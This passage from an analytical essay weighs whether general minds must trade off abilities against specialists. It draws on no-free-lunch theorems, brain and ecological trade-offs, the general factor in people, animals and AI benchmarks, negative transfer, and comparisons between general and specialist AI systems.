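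They propose favoring rules that are easy to reach from the information a learner already has. Their proof that a specialist can win only by knowing more relies on this preference, which doesn't guarantee that the learner will be right.

Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suspect that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how their methods get around the theorems. Anyone who claims to have a method that is better in general should say which problems it suits. Wolpert and Macready make the same point: a method does well to the extent that it fits the problems it is applied to.

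Some related results don't average over problems, so changing the weights doesn't affect them. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) starts from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next bit in a sequence, a second program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction. The first program then gets every bit wrong. Yet the sequence is perfectly regular, since a program produces it, and a learner that used the second program to predict would never make a mistake. Every learning program therefore fails at some learnable task.

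Belot shows that such failures are far more common than successes. Suppose a learner succeeds on a sequence if it eventually predicts every bit correctly. Then the sequences on which any given method succeeds can be put in a numbered list, but there are too many failures to list this way. Even Solomonoff induction does worse than chance forever on some sequences, according to *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*.

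These results rule out a perfect learner. But the sequence that the learner fails to predict in Putnam's argument depends on the learner's own predictions. A poker player who could simulate an opponent might create a situation like this, but proteins do not change shape in response to a scientist's guesses. Putnam also pointed out that for every learning machine there is another that can learn everything the first can and more. If people count as learning machines, this means that human learning ability is not an upper limit. It is still a weak argument for superintelligence, because the other machine's advantage might be a single useless sequence.

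Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "general" has no definite meaning when applied to a system until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Suppose a general system must succeed at at least 95 percent of tasks. If we replace 6 percent of the tasks with one it always fails, it can succeed at no more than 94 percent and is no longer general. Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can have this effect, but the proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate, here 5 percent.

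Majumdar objects to the term "human-level" on similar grounds, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools. If those who argue for a ceiling on AI ability limit their prediction to the tasks that people do now, it is clear enough to test, but a theorem about the average over all possible tasks can no longer support it.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner is best at everything and that every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations over others. Human biases come from evolution, upbringing and culture. The need for a bias would keep machines near the human level only if human biases were already close to the best possible for the problems people care about, and if more memory and computing time added little. The theorems can't show that human biases are this good, because every bias performs equally well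 when averaged over all possible problems.

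## Whether abilities trade off in brains

Biology might show that human minds are close to the best possible, which mathematics alone can't do. Evolution has been changing brains for hundreds of millions of years, so if a better brain were easy to evolve, animals should already have it. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig make the best biological case for compromise in "Why Aren't We Smarter Already", a 2011 article about drugs that people take to improve their attention or memory. Researchers have improved the memory of mice by increasing the number of one type of receptor in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. This looks like a small change, yet as far as Hills and Hertwig know, no wild population has it.

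They think such improvements are missing because too much of an ability can harm performance on the task it serves or harm some other ability.

### Too much focus

Many tasks require people to decide when to stop one thing and try another. Someone asked to name as many animals as possible might start with farm animals, then do better by switching to sea creatures once farm animals become hard to think of. They would miss easy answers if they switched too early and waste time if they switched too late.

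Hills and Hertwig describe this choice with a formula. Let F(t) be the payoff from spending t seconds on one goal, and let T be the time it takes to switch to another. The average payoff per second is then F(t)/(t + T). Their example uses F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and T = 5 seconds. The first second on a goal adds 0.45 to the payoff, and the tenth adds only 0.002.

It pays to stay while the current goal earns more per second than the average, and to leave once it earns less. At the best moment to switch, the two are equal:

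0.6e^(−0.6t) = (1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

Multiplying both sides by (t + 5)e^(0.6t) and rearranging gives e^(0.6t) = 4 + 0.6t, which is true when t is about 2.9 seconds.

| Seconds on each goal | Payoff from each goal | Payoff per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 2.9 | 0.82 | 0.104 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.040 |

A drug that lengthens attention would therefore help someone who gives up after one second but harm someone who already switches at the right time. If the second person spent ten seconds on each goal, their performance would fall by more than a third.

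Experiments with stimulant drugs fit this pattern. In one that Hills and Hertwig cite, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved the performance of people with lower IQs but not those with higher IQs. In another, amphetamine helped low performers on a word-association task and made high performers worse. The people with higher IQs may not have improved on modafinil because they were already near the top of the test's scale, but that wouldn't explain why amphetamine made high performers worse.

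This trade-off also applies to machines, because any system with limited time has to decide when to move on. But it limits how long a mind should focus, not how well it can perform. If a mind did everything twice as fast, including switching, its best time on each goal would fall to about 1.5 seconds and its payoff per second would double to 0.209. Cutting only the switching time, from five seconds to one, would raise the best payoff per second to 0.237. So people could have exactly the right amount of focus for their brains and still do much worse than a faster mind.

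### Gains in one ability and losses in another

Hills and Hertwig also describe trade-offs between tasks. High doses of caffeine can make people anxious and their hands less steady. People with a large working memory, which holds information for immediate use, do better on many tests but often fail to notice when someone across a noisy room says their name.

The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed limitless. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because their expressions kept changing and he noticed every difference. Hills and Hertwig suggest that such a memory gets in the way of abstraction, since it keeps unimportant details along with important ones. This is plausible, but it rests on a single case. A computer can keep both the detail and the abstraction, by storing every photograph of a face along with a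 short description of the features that stay the same.

Hills and Hertwig argue that once evolution has found the best balance between two abilities, if one improves, the loss in the other will outweigh the gain. Suppose again that skill equals the square root of the resources devoted to it. A brain that divides 100 units equally between two skills scores 7.1 in each. Moving 20 units from the second skill to the first raises the first by 1.3, to 8.4, and lowers the second by 1.6, to 5.5.

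The loss is larger only if the brain has already reached the best balance and both skills matter equally. Hills and Hertwig point out that if the first skill is still too weak, the brain gains more from strengthening it than it loses. They also deny that trade-offs make the human mind optimal or impossible to improve, but they think it extremely unlikely that anyone could enhance it across every domain at once.

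Some people regard savants as perhaps the clearest natural evidence that abilities trade off in brains. Savants have a spectacular skill, such as calculating dates or drawing from memory, but poor abilities elsewhere. But many people use the word only for someone who has both, so savants can't show how often great skill comes with a disability. Better evidence comes from experiments that use magnetic pulses to temporarily shut down part of a healthy person's brain. Some people then show savant-like skills, which suggests that ordinary brain activity had been suppressing them.

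*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that some savants, including people who acquired their skill later in life, have no notable weaknesses, which would be hard to explain if every unusual skill came at the expense of other abilities. The essay suggests that an injury or unusual development occasionally pushes a brain into a better arrangement that evolution would probably never have found by small steps. Such changes usually just cause damage, because there are far more ways to harm a brain than to improve it. On this view, many savants have disabilities because of the crude way they got their skill, and an engineer who could build the skill directly would avoid causing them. Nobody has shown how to do that in a brain.

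### Generalists and specialists in ecology

Ecologists have a similar puzzle about whole organisms. A species that can live in many environments should replace those that can live in only one, unless being a generalist has some disadvantage. Ecologists usually explain the survival of specialists by a trade-off, in which adapting to one environment makes an organism do worse in others.

Visher and Boots (2020) review the evidence, mainly on viruses and other parasites, in *The problem of mediocre generalists*. They find that trade-offs exist in some cases but are far from universal. Viruses that do well in one host may do worse, equally well or better in another.

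Results from single experiments are just as mixed. In *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, parasites that adapted to one genetic type of host became worse at infecting other types. In *Are adaptation costs necessary to build up a local adaptation pattern?*, Magalhães, Blanchet and colleagues (2009) moved spider mites from cucumber plants to tomato and pepper plants, and the mites adapted within 15 generations. Each group did best on its own plant, which biologists often take as a sign of a trade-off, but the mites had improved most on the plant they lived on without becoming worse on the others. A specialist can therefore beat a generalist at its own task without having become worse at other tasks.

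A larger experiment on yeast showed both patterns (*Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*, 2023). Fasanello, Liu and colleagues grew 448 lineages for 50 days, about 500 generations. Some lived with a constant level of salt or copper, which are toxic to yeast in large amounts, and others with a level that changed every day. Yeast that adapted to high salt usually grew less well without it, but adapting to copper rarely had this drawback.

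Most lineages in changing conditions gave up some performance for breadth, but a few became generalists that outgrew the specialists in the specialists' own environment. Those specialists can't have been on the frontier, even after 500 generations in a single environment. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that changing conditions helped some lineages reach solutions that are hard to find by steady improvement in one environment.

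Biologists may also miss real costs. Visher and Boots note that laboratory animals and microbes usually have plenty of food, which can hide a weakness, and that the cost may affect a trait nobody measured. Costs can also appear late. In one experiment, generalists at first adapted to several foods as quickly as specialists, but later fell behind. Other research on yeast offers a possible explanation. Many strains were inside the frontier and could improve at several tasks together, but strains on it could not. Finding no cost in a short experiment is therefore weak evidence against a trade-off, though it is good evidence that the organisms had not yet reached the frontier.

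Generalists can also do worse even without a trade-off. Suppose each insect lives on one kind of plant, but its descendants may live on another. A mutation that is harmful only on tomato plants can spread during the generations spent on peppers. The generalist then slowly loses abilities it could have kept.

Long experiments with bacteria suggest that abilities are lost both through trade-offs and through the gradual build-up of harmful mutations. After 20,000 generations on a new food, bacteria had lost abilities in other environments, and most of the loss came soon after they adapted, as a trade-off predicts. When other researchers retested the lines after 50,000 generations, those with high mutation rates had lost more than the rest, as a build-up of mutations predicts. Machines can avoid this second kind of loss more easily than bacteria, because engineers can keep testing a system on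 all its tasks and go back to an earlier version if it gets worse at one of them.

### Scores that rise together

Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across the people tested, so people who are good at one kind of test tend to be good at others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and psychologists call it the positive manifold. If mental abilities compete for resources, we might instead expect people who are good at one kind of test to be bad at others.

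Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the pattern holds across many populations and sets of tests, and he also finds it in AI models' scores. The first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of that variation. Psychologists call the ability or statistical pattern behind this component the general factor, or g.

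A simple case shows what these percentages mean. If there are k tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the general factor explains 46 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 10 percent if the tests were unrelated. Even a strong general factor therefore leaves about half the variation unexplained, and people still have strengths and weaknesses.

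Psychologists disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Some think g reflects a single property of the brain, such as how fast it processes information. Others think each test uses many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. Abilities may also help each other develop, as when a child with a large vocabulary learns more from books. This last explanation would weaken the compromise view, which requires abilities to compete more than they help each other.

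Researchers have looked for a general factor in animals too. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that one factor explained 38 to 43 percent of the variation in several experiments on mice, and that most birds tested, except song sparrows, gave similar results. In their own tests of 22 pigeons, Flaim and Blaisdell found something like a general factor across learning, memory and flexibility, but it split in two when they added a reaction-time task.

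The evidence from primates is also uneven. Cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, show a general factor that explains a small part of the variation in each task. *A Modular Mind?* found that one factor was not enough to explain the variation in chimpanzees. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) warns that the usual statistical methods can mislead when researchers misapply them.

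Comparisons between species show a stronger pattern. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles for examples of primates inventing new behavior, learning from each other, using tools and extracting hidden food. They added reports of deception from an earlier survey and corrected the counts for how much scientists had studied each species. Across 62 species, the five measures rose together, and one component explained 65 percent of the variation. Species with high scores also tended to have larger brains and to learn better in captivity.

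If primate minds were mostly collections of separate specialist skills, we would not expect the measures to rise together. Deaner et al. (2006) also point out in *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others* that researchers have found few narrow mental abilities unique to one kind of primate. The counts are a rough guide to ability, since they depend on what people happened to see and publish, but they suggest that evolution has repeatedly made some primates better at many things at once. Reader and colleagues conclude that high general intelligence evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

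### Why both patterns can be true

The positive manifold doesn't refute Hills and Hertwig. The Y-model shows that if people differ enough in their total mental resources, the same people will score high on most tests, even if each person's abilities compete for those resources.

A scorpion mother with a given amount of energy can have many small offspring or a few large ones. In data on ten species, the trade-off was easier to see where mothers differed more in how they divided their energy than in how much they invested in total.

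The primates that Reader and colleagues compared differ in resources, most obviously in brain size. A larger brain could raise all five measures even if the skills compete within a brain of fixed size. Among people, the correlation between brain size and mental ability is only about 0.4, so size accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in ability. Health, schooling, harmful mutations and the way neurons connect could all contribute to the rest.

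The general factor, g, also can't show whether any one mind is general. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g is a feature of the population tested, not a measure of its members. If everyone had the same broad abilities, their scores wouldn't differ and there would be no general factor.

A direct test for a trade-off has to change how one brain uses its resources while keeping their total about the same. The experiments with drugs and magnetic pulses come closer to this than any comparison between people, so they are better evidence. They involve few abilities, but Hills and Hertwig are probably right that abilities sometimes compete within a brain.

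The positive manifold is more useful for judging whether people are near the frontier. Von Neumann's example suggested that the typical person is well inside it. The size of the general factor suggests that many people are, since their weaknesses can't all result from strengths in other abilities.

### The physical limits on brains

*There are no free lunches* lists several reasons why brains can't keep growing or speeding up. Some of these reasons would not affect a machine.

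| Constraint | How it limits brains | How it affects machines |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | The energy has to come from food | They need energy too, but people can supply much more |
| Heat | Brain tissue survives only a narrow range of temperatures | They need cooling, but can spread over a whole building |
| Birth canal | A baby's head has to fit through it | No effect |
| Noise in neurons | Very small neurons would fire at random | Chips make different errors, which designers can often correct |
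| Signal speed | Distant parts of a large brain take too long to communicate | Delays still matter, but signals travel far faster |

The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy. In newborns the share is about 60 percent (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*). Mother and child therefore compete for food during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Babies could be born with smaller heads and grow more after birth, but a longer childhood was very dangerous for most of human history.

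In brains, reducing signal delay conflicts with reducing noise. Packing neurons closer together makes signals arrive sooner, but the neurons must then be smaller. Human cortical neurons are already close to the size at which the ion channels in their membranes open at random often enough to cause false signals. A larger brain has room for larger neurons, but its connections are longer. At 30 meters a second, a signal takes five milliseconds to cross 15 centimeters of brain, while a signal at the speed of light could travel 1,500 kilometers in that time.

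Energy, heat and delay limit data centers, and moving information between chips can slow a computation considerably. But these limits apply at a far larger scale than in a brain, as Legg's comparison of the two showed.

### What evolution would have improved

Hills and Hertwig's question can also help identify improvements that evolution missed. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose an "evolutionary optimality challenge", in which anyone who wants to enhance people should explain why people have not already evolved that way. If there is no good explanation, the change probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of explanation that would meet the challenge.

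Circumstances have changed since human brains evolved. A brain that burned more calories could have been fatal to a hunter-gatherer in a bad season, but many people today would welcome burning more. Constantly watching for predators was once worth the distraction, but office workers now need to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person might now gain from better mathematical ability even at the expense of smell or navigation.

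Another possible explanation is that evolution favors traits that lead to more descendants, which may not be the traits people value. For example, people value contraception because it prevents pregnancy, and evolution would not have provided it for the same reason. Intelligence can conflict with reproduction too. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, found that females that did better on cognitive tests were less successful at raising young. Evolution might limit intelligence in such a species even if greater intelligence harmed no other mental ability.

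Hills and Hertwig's asymmetry can also reverse when people value one skill more than another. In the square-root example, moving resources raised one skill by 1.3 points and lowered the other by 1.6, which is a net loss if both skills count equally. If people care twice as much about the first skill, the gain is worth 2.6 and the change is an improvement.

Finally, evolution may have been unable to make the improvement. It could probably never have produced silicon chips, however useful they would have been to an animal. It also gets stuck when every small step toward an improvement makes things worse. Bostrom and colleagues give the appendix as a possible example. People might be better off without one, and a surgeon can remove it in one step. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution can't easily shrink it away.

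Evolution can be slow even when nothing blocks it. A mutation that improves reproductive success by 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, about as long as modern humans have existed. Human brains may therefore lack some improvements that would have been useful all along.

These explanations show why an evolved optimum need not limit an engineer, but not that engineers can already improve on it. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that evolution often achieves with primitive means what people can't do with the best technology. An engineer with better materials and more energy could still fail for lack of a good design.

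The challenge is also hard to meet for some parts of the brain. Staying awake longer seems like an obvious improvement, and stimulants make it possible. But sleep does more than save energy, and scientists don't fully understand its other functions. If it only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less, and a machine would need nothing like it. If one of its other functions is something that any learning system needs, such as sorting out the day's memories, engineers will have to provide it in another form, and machines will have some of the same drawbacks.

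## Whether abilities trade off in AI models

AI models should be easier to study than brains. Researchers can give hundreds of models the same tests, train one model on different mixes of tasks, or run the same model in several roles. Most published evidence comes from comparing different models' test scores, the least direct of these methods.

### A general factor in AI benchmarks

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as people do on mental tests. Krakauer collected scores for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores are missing, because early models were never tested on newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting scores on older ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general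 knowledge, grade-school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science. A single component explained 90 percent of the variation in these models' scores on the five.

Krakauer also grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis without the science benchmark. The table compares his results with those of two larger studies: Ilić and Gignac (2024), which he cites, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

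| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, models with all five scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 4 | 79% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
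| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer calls the pattern in the last four rows a rise and fall. He argues that in 2023 every developer was training bigger models on more data, so models differed mainly in how far they had been scaled up. Some developers then built models that reason at length before answering, while others tuned models for code. This explanation is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer also compared his components with those from randomly shuffled scores and found no sign of a second factor in any group large enough to test.

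The *ADELE technical blog* notes that other researchers have found two or three factors. It attributes the disagreement to the changing set of models and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of thinking. A narrow set of benchmarks can also exaggerate the general factor, because scores on tests that measure nearly the same thing will correlate.

The general factor also reflects how much models differ in resources. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analyzed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was probably a proxy for model size. Some language models are a thousand times larger than others, and the Y-model shows that such large differences in resources can hide trade-offs, so a strong general factor among these models is poor evidence against trade-offs.

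Krakauer tried to correct for progress over time by subtracting from each model's score the score he would expect given its release date. One component still explained 77 percent of the variation on the five benchmarks. But developers often release small and large models in the same month, so much of the difference in model size remains after this correction.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses the general factor to put models on a single scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, so it can compare models that never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which comes from educational testing. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

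1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model thirty points above it should score 95 percent. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

A single number summarizes a model's ability fairly well because models that score higher on one benchmark usually score higher on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. It warns that comparing models from different years raises these correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

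But the index can't show a trade-off, because two models with opposite strengths can have the same score. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on it in November 2026, although Fable did much better on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component of benchmark scores besides general capability, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. This component is much smaller than the first and only just larger than random data would produce. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, which involve working through many steps with tools, but are worse at vision and perhaps mathematics than their overall level would suggest.

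The method would have produced an apparent trade-off like this one even if abilities did not trade off. The second component has to be independent of the first. If the first gives every benchmark a positive weight, as a general factor does, the second must give some benchmarks positive weights and others negative ones, so some contrast between strengths and weaknesses will always appear. The particular contrast can still be informative, for example about which skills a company chose to work on.

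### Negative correlations beneath the general factor

Krakauer makes the stronger claim that, once the general factor is accounted for, getting better at one thing comes at the expense of another. He removed that factor from the five-benchmark scores and measured the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that knowledge trades off against code, and grade-school arithmetic against competition mathematics.

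Much of this result follows from arithmetic. If the general component weights all benchmarks equally, removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average score from its score on each benchmark (after putting the benchmarks on a common scale). Each model's remaining scores then add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With two benchmarks, the remaining scores are exact opposites, so their correlation is always −1.

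For more benchmarks, let s² be the variance of each remainder, which we assume is the same for all of them, and let r be their average correlation. The remainders add up to zero for every model, so the variance of their sum is also zero:

Ks² + K(K − 1)rs² = 0

Dividing by Ks² gives r = −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. The weights in Krakauer's data were almost equal, between 0.44 and 0.46, and his average correlation was −0.24. He would have found an average close to −0.25 whether or not the models' skills competed.

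The mathematical constraint fixes only the average correlation, so the individual correlations could still be informative. The remainders for competition mathematics and science had a correlation of +0.59, and those for arithmetic and programming +0.53. The correlation between arithmetic and science was −0.80, far below the average. Krakauer takes this pattern as evidence of two competing groups of skills, reasoning and execution.

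The same pattern can appear when abilities don't compete, if some tests are easier than others. Suppose three models take two easy tests and two hard ones, and each model gets the same score on both easy tests and the same score on both hard tests.

| Model | Each easy test | Each hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 10 |
| Middling | 90 | 20 |
| Strong | 95 | 60 |

Whenever one skill improves, so does the other. The general component explains 86 percent of the variation. Once it is removed, the two easy tests correlate at +1 with each other, as do the two hard tests, and each easy test correlates at −1 with each hard one. The middling model looks like a specialist in easy tests only because scores on easy tests rise first.

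Krakauer's benchmarks also became easy at different times, and grade-school arithmetic is much easier than PhD-level science. He found a similar negative correlation between those two within each of two shorter periods (−0.74 and −0.77) and takes this as a sign that the conflict is real. But each period had only seven models, which still ranged from weak to strong, so the difference in difficulty could explain those results too.

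When he corrected for release date but left the general component in, all ten correlations were positive, even the one between arithmetic and science (+0.47). None of this shows whether skills in AI models compete, because the models compared had very different resources.

### Negative transfer

A better test is to change what a model learns while keeping its size the same. Training a neural network means gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to reduce its error. The training program calculates how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and the list of these values is called the gradient. If two tasks share a parameter, raising it may reduce error on one task and increase error on the other.

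Suppose a model has a single parameter w. Its error is (w − 1)² on one task and (w + 1)² on another. A model trained only on the first task would end up at w = 1, and one trained only on the second at w = −1, each with no error on its own task. A model trained equally on both ends up at w = 0, with an error of 1 on each. There the two gradients are equal and opposite, so they cancel and more training doesn't help.

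This is a simple case of negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues give two causes of negative transfer, conflicting gradients and competition for limited capacity, and the example has both. The tasks conflict only because they share one parameter. A model with two parameters and a way to identify the task could use one parameter for each task and make no error on either.

Sharing a setting between similar tasks can help. Suppose the best setting is 1.0 for one task and 0.8 for another, and the model has to estimate these from noisy data. It can estimate each separately or use the average of the two estimates for both tasks. The average is off by 0.1 for each task, which adds 0.01 to the squared error, but averaging two independent estimates halves the squared error due to noise.

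| Data for each task | Squared error, separate settings | Squared error, shared setting |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.25 | 0.135 |
| A lot | 0.001 | 0.0105 |

The generalist's error is about half the specialist's when data are scarce, but ten times the specialist's when data are plentiful. This is consistent with the examples both sides cite. A broad model can beat a specialist at a task with little data by using what it learned from related tasks, while a specialist does best where data are plentiful and the task has little in common with others. Most tasks fall in between, and a large model can share some parameters across tasks while keeping others separate.

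### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models now keep some of their parameters in separate blocks, called experts. In these mixture-of-experts models, a small component called a router selects a few experts for each piece of text. For example, a model with 5 billion shared parameters and 64 experts of 1 billion parameters each stores 69 billion parameters in total. If the router selects two experts at a time, the model uses only 7 billion parameters for each piece of text.

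When two tasks use different experts, they can't require conflicting changes to those experts' parameters. Adding experts also gives the model more capacity without much increasing the computation for each word. Goldfeder and colleagues take the success of this design as evidence that uniform, fully shared models don't work as well. They are probably right that full sharing hurts performance, but engineers can use this design to reduce the harm without giving up breadth.

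The router doesn't remove every conflict. All tasks still use the shared parameters, and the router can choose the wrong experts. The developer also has to store all the experts and find enough data to train them. The divisions the router learns may not match subjects such as law or chemistry, so there may be no separate "chemistry expert" that engineers could improve on its own.

### When a generalist can match every specialist

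In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proves that under certain conditions breadth does not reduce a model's performance. The proof covers models that predict the next word of a text, including both ordinary language models and mixtures of experts.

A model can predict well only if it distinguishes between situations that call for different words. Let W be the actual situation, C the text so far, Y the next word, and X the category in which the model puts the situation. The lowest average error that any model using those categories can reach is

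H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model identified the situation exactly. The second is the extra error from putting different situations in the same category. Suppose a patient has either measles or flu, with equal probability, and the next word is "rash" for measles and "cough" for flu. A model that treats the two diseases as the same has an extra error of one bit, because the best it can do is give each word a probability of one half.

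Suppose a generalist divides its time equally between medicine and chess. Its overall extra error is the average of its extra errors on the two tasks. Neither can be negative, so if the average is zero, both must be zero. The generalist then predicts medical text and chess text as well as the best possible specialist in each. A chess specialist that never learned to tell measles from flu does worse than the generalist on medical questions.

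The result depends on the model having enough capacity. Dalla Riva shows that some extra error is unavoidable if no model of a given size can make all the distinctions that both tasks need. Adding tasks usually adds distinctions, so a broad model needs more capacity than a narrow one to avoid this error. This agrees with the chess-and-translation example, in which a generalist needs a larger budget to match several specialists.

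Dalla Riva also studies models that are penalized for complexity. Such a model keeps a distinction only if it improves prediction by more than the penalty. Separating two equally common situations adds one bit of complexity, so it has to improve prediction by more than β bits, where β is the penalty per bit of complexity.

Suppose the difference between measles and flu matters in one of every ten texts a medical model processes, but in only one of every 10,000 for a general model. The average improvement from learning the difference is 0.1 bits for the medical model and 0.0001 bits for the general one. If β is 0.01, the medical model keeps the distinction and the general model drops it. A general model under such a penalty would lose its rarest skills first, even if it stayed strong at common ones. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training applies exactly this penalty.

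The theorem describes the best a model could do, but training often finds something worse. A model may also make the right distinction internally and still fail to use it in its answer. So the theorem shows that breadth need not always reduce skill, but it doesn't show how close real general models come to the specialists.

### General models in programming contests

A fair comparison between a general model and a specialized one would use the same amount of data and computing power for both. Few published comparisons do this, because companies usually spend far more on their general models.

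OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) describes how the company trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming and added strategies that its engineers had designed for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem and used hand-designed rules to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field.

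OpenAI later gave the same problems to an early version of o3, a newer general model, without these strategies and with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored about 396 points, enough for a gold medal. On Codeforces, a site that rates competitive programmers, o3 reached an estimated rating of 2,724, compared with 2,214 for o1-ioi.

This shows how quickly a better general model can overtake a specialist, but it doesn't show that specializing is useless. The newer model also had much more training in reasoning, so the two models differed in more than specialization. OpenAI didn't compare o3 with a version of o3 tuned as heavily for the olympiad as the specialist was, which might have done better still.

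Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this kind of result by distinguishing knowledge of a field from focus on it. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but they think the system will still gain from working only on proteins. The programming result supports the first prediction, since o3 replaced human-designed strategies with ones it had learned, but it doesn't test whether a system gains from working on only one field.

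### Specialists and generalists built from one model

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison by using the same language model for generalists and specialists. In most of its tests, each specialist is a copy of the model with its own instructions and a limited role, such as planning or checking. A "complete agent" is a copy that can use every tool and try to solve the whole problem.

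The specialists work in an artificial market. At each step, the agents that rate themselves as suitable bid, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward. Agents that run out of money disappear and rich ones produce copies with slightly different instructions, but the model's parameters never change.

Qi and colleagues tested whether a generalist would take over this market. The tasks were questions about company finances, and each specialist could use only one of four tools, such as a database of company filings or a web search. The researchers added a generalist with access to all four. It produced a few copies after about a dozen tasks but soon shrank back to a single agent, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. The researchers think the generalist failed because its instructions had to cover too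 many duties and became vague.

Specialist agents won this 2026 contest, but it measured survival in a market, where success depended on the bidding rules as well as the quality of an agent's work. The specialists also shared all their parameters, so the result can't show that knowledge of one subject crowds out knowledge of another inside a model. It suggests that dividing up instructions can help even when the underlying model is general.

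The test scores suggest a modest advantage for the specialists. On the financial questions, a team of specialists scored 45 percent before the market had changed any agent's instructions, the same as a single complete agent. After 30 training tasks, the team reached 60 percent, while a complete agent that could also improve itself reached 50 percent. The initial division of labor therefore brought no gain, and the advantage came from refining it. When the researchers repeated the training, the specialists averaged 52.5 percent.

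In mathematics, the specialists' best run scored 57.0 percent, against 51.9 percent for the complete agent. But the specialists averaged 43.9 percent over several runs, so the complete agent usually scored higher. The specialists were at a disadvantage because they could write only short answers.

A chip-design test included a more traditional specialist, DOSA, a method that engineers designed for the task. The goal was to run image-recognition calculations on a chip with the lowest product of energy and time. DOSA scored 80.2, a complete agent built from a general language model scored 43.1, and the market of specialists built from the same model scored 39.3. The general model scored far better than the purpose-built method, and dividing it into roles improved the result by another 9 percent.

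### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the standard example of what a specialist can do, and Goldfeder and colleagues give it as their main case. Google DeepMind designed both its architecture and its training for predicting protein shapes. In 2020 it won the field's main prediction contest by a large margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

But AlphaFold beat other specialist methods. No general AI system with comparable resources competed, so the contest couldn't show that a general system would have done worse. AlphaFold's success is better evidence that one team found an excellent design for an important problem.

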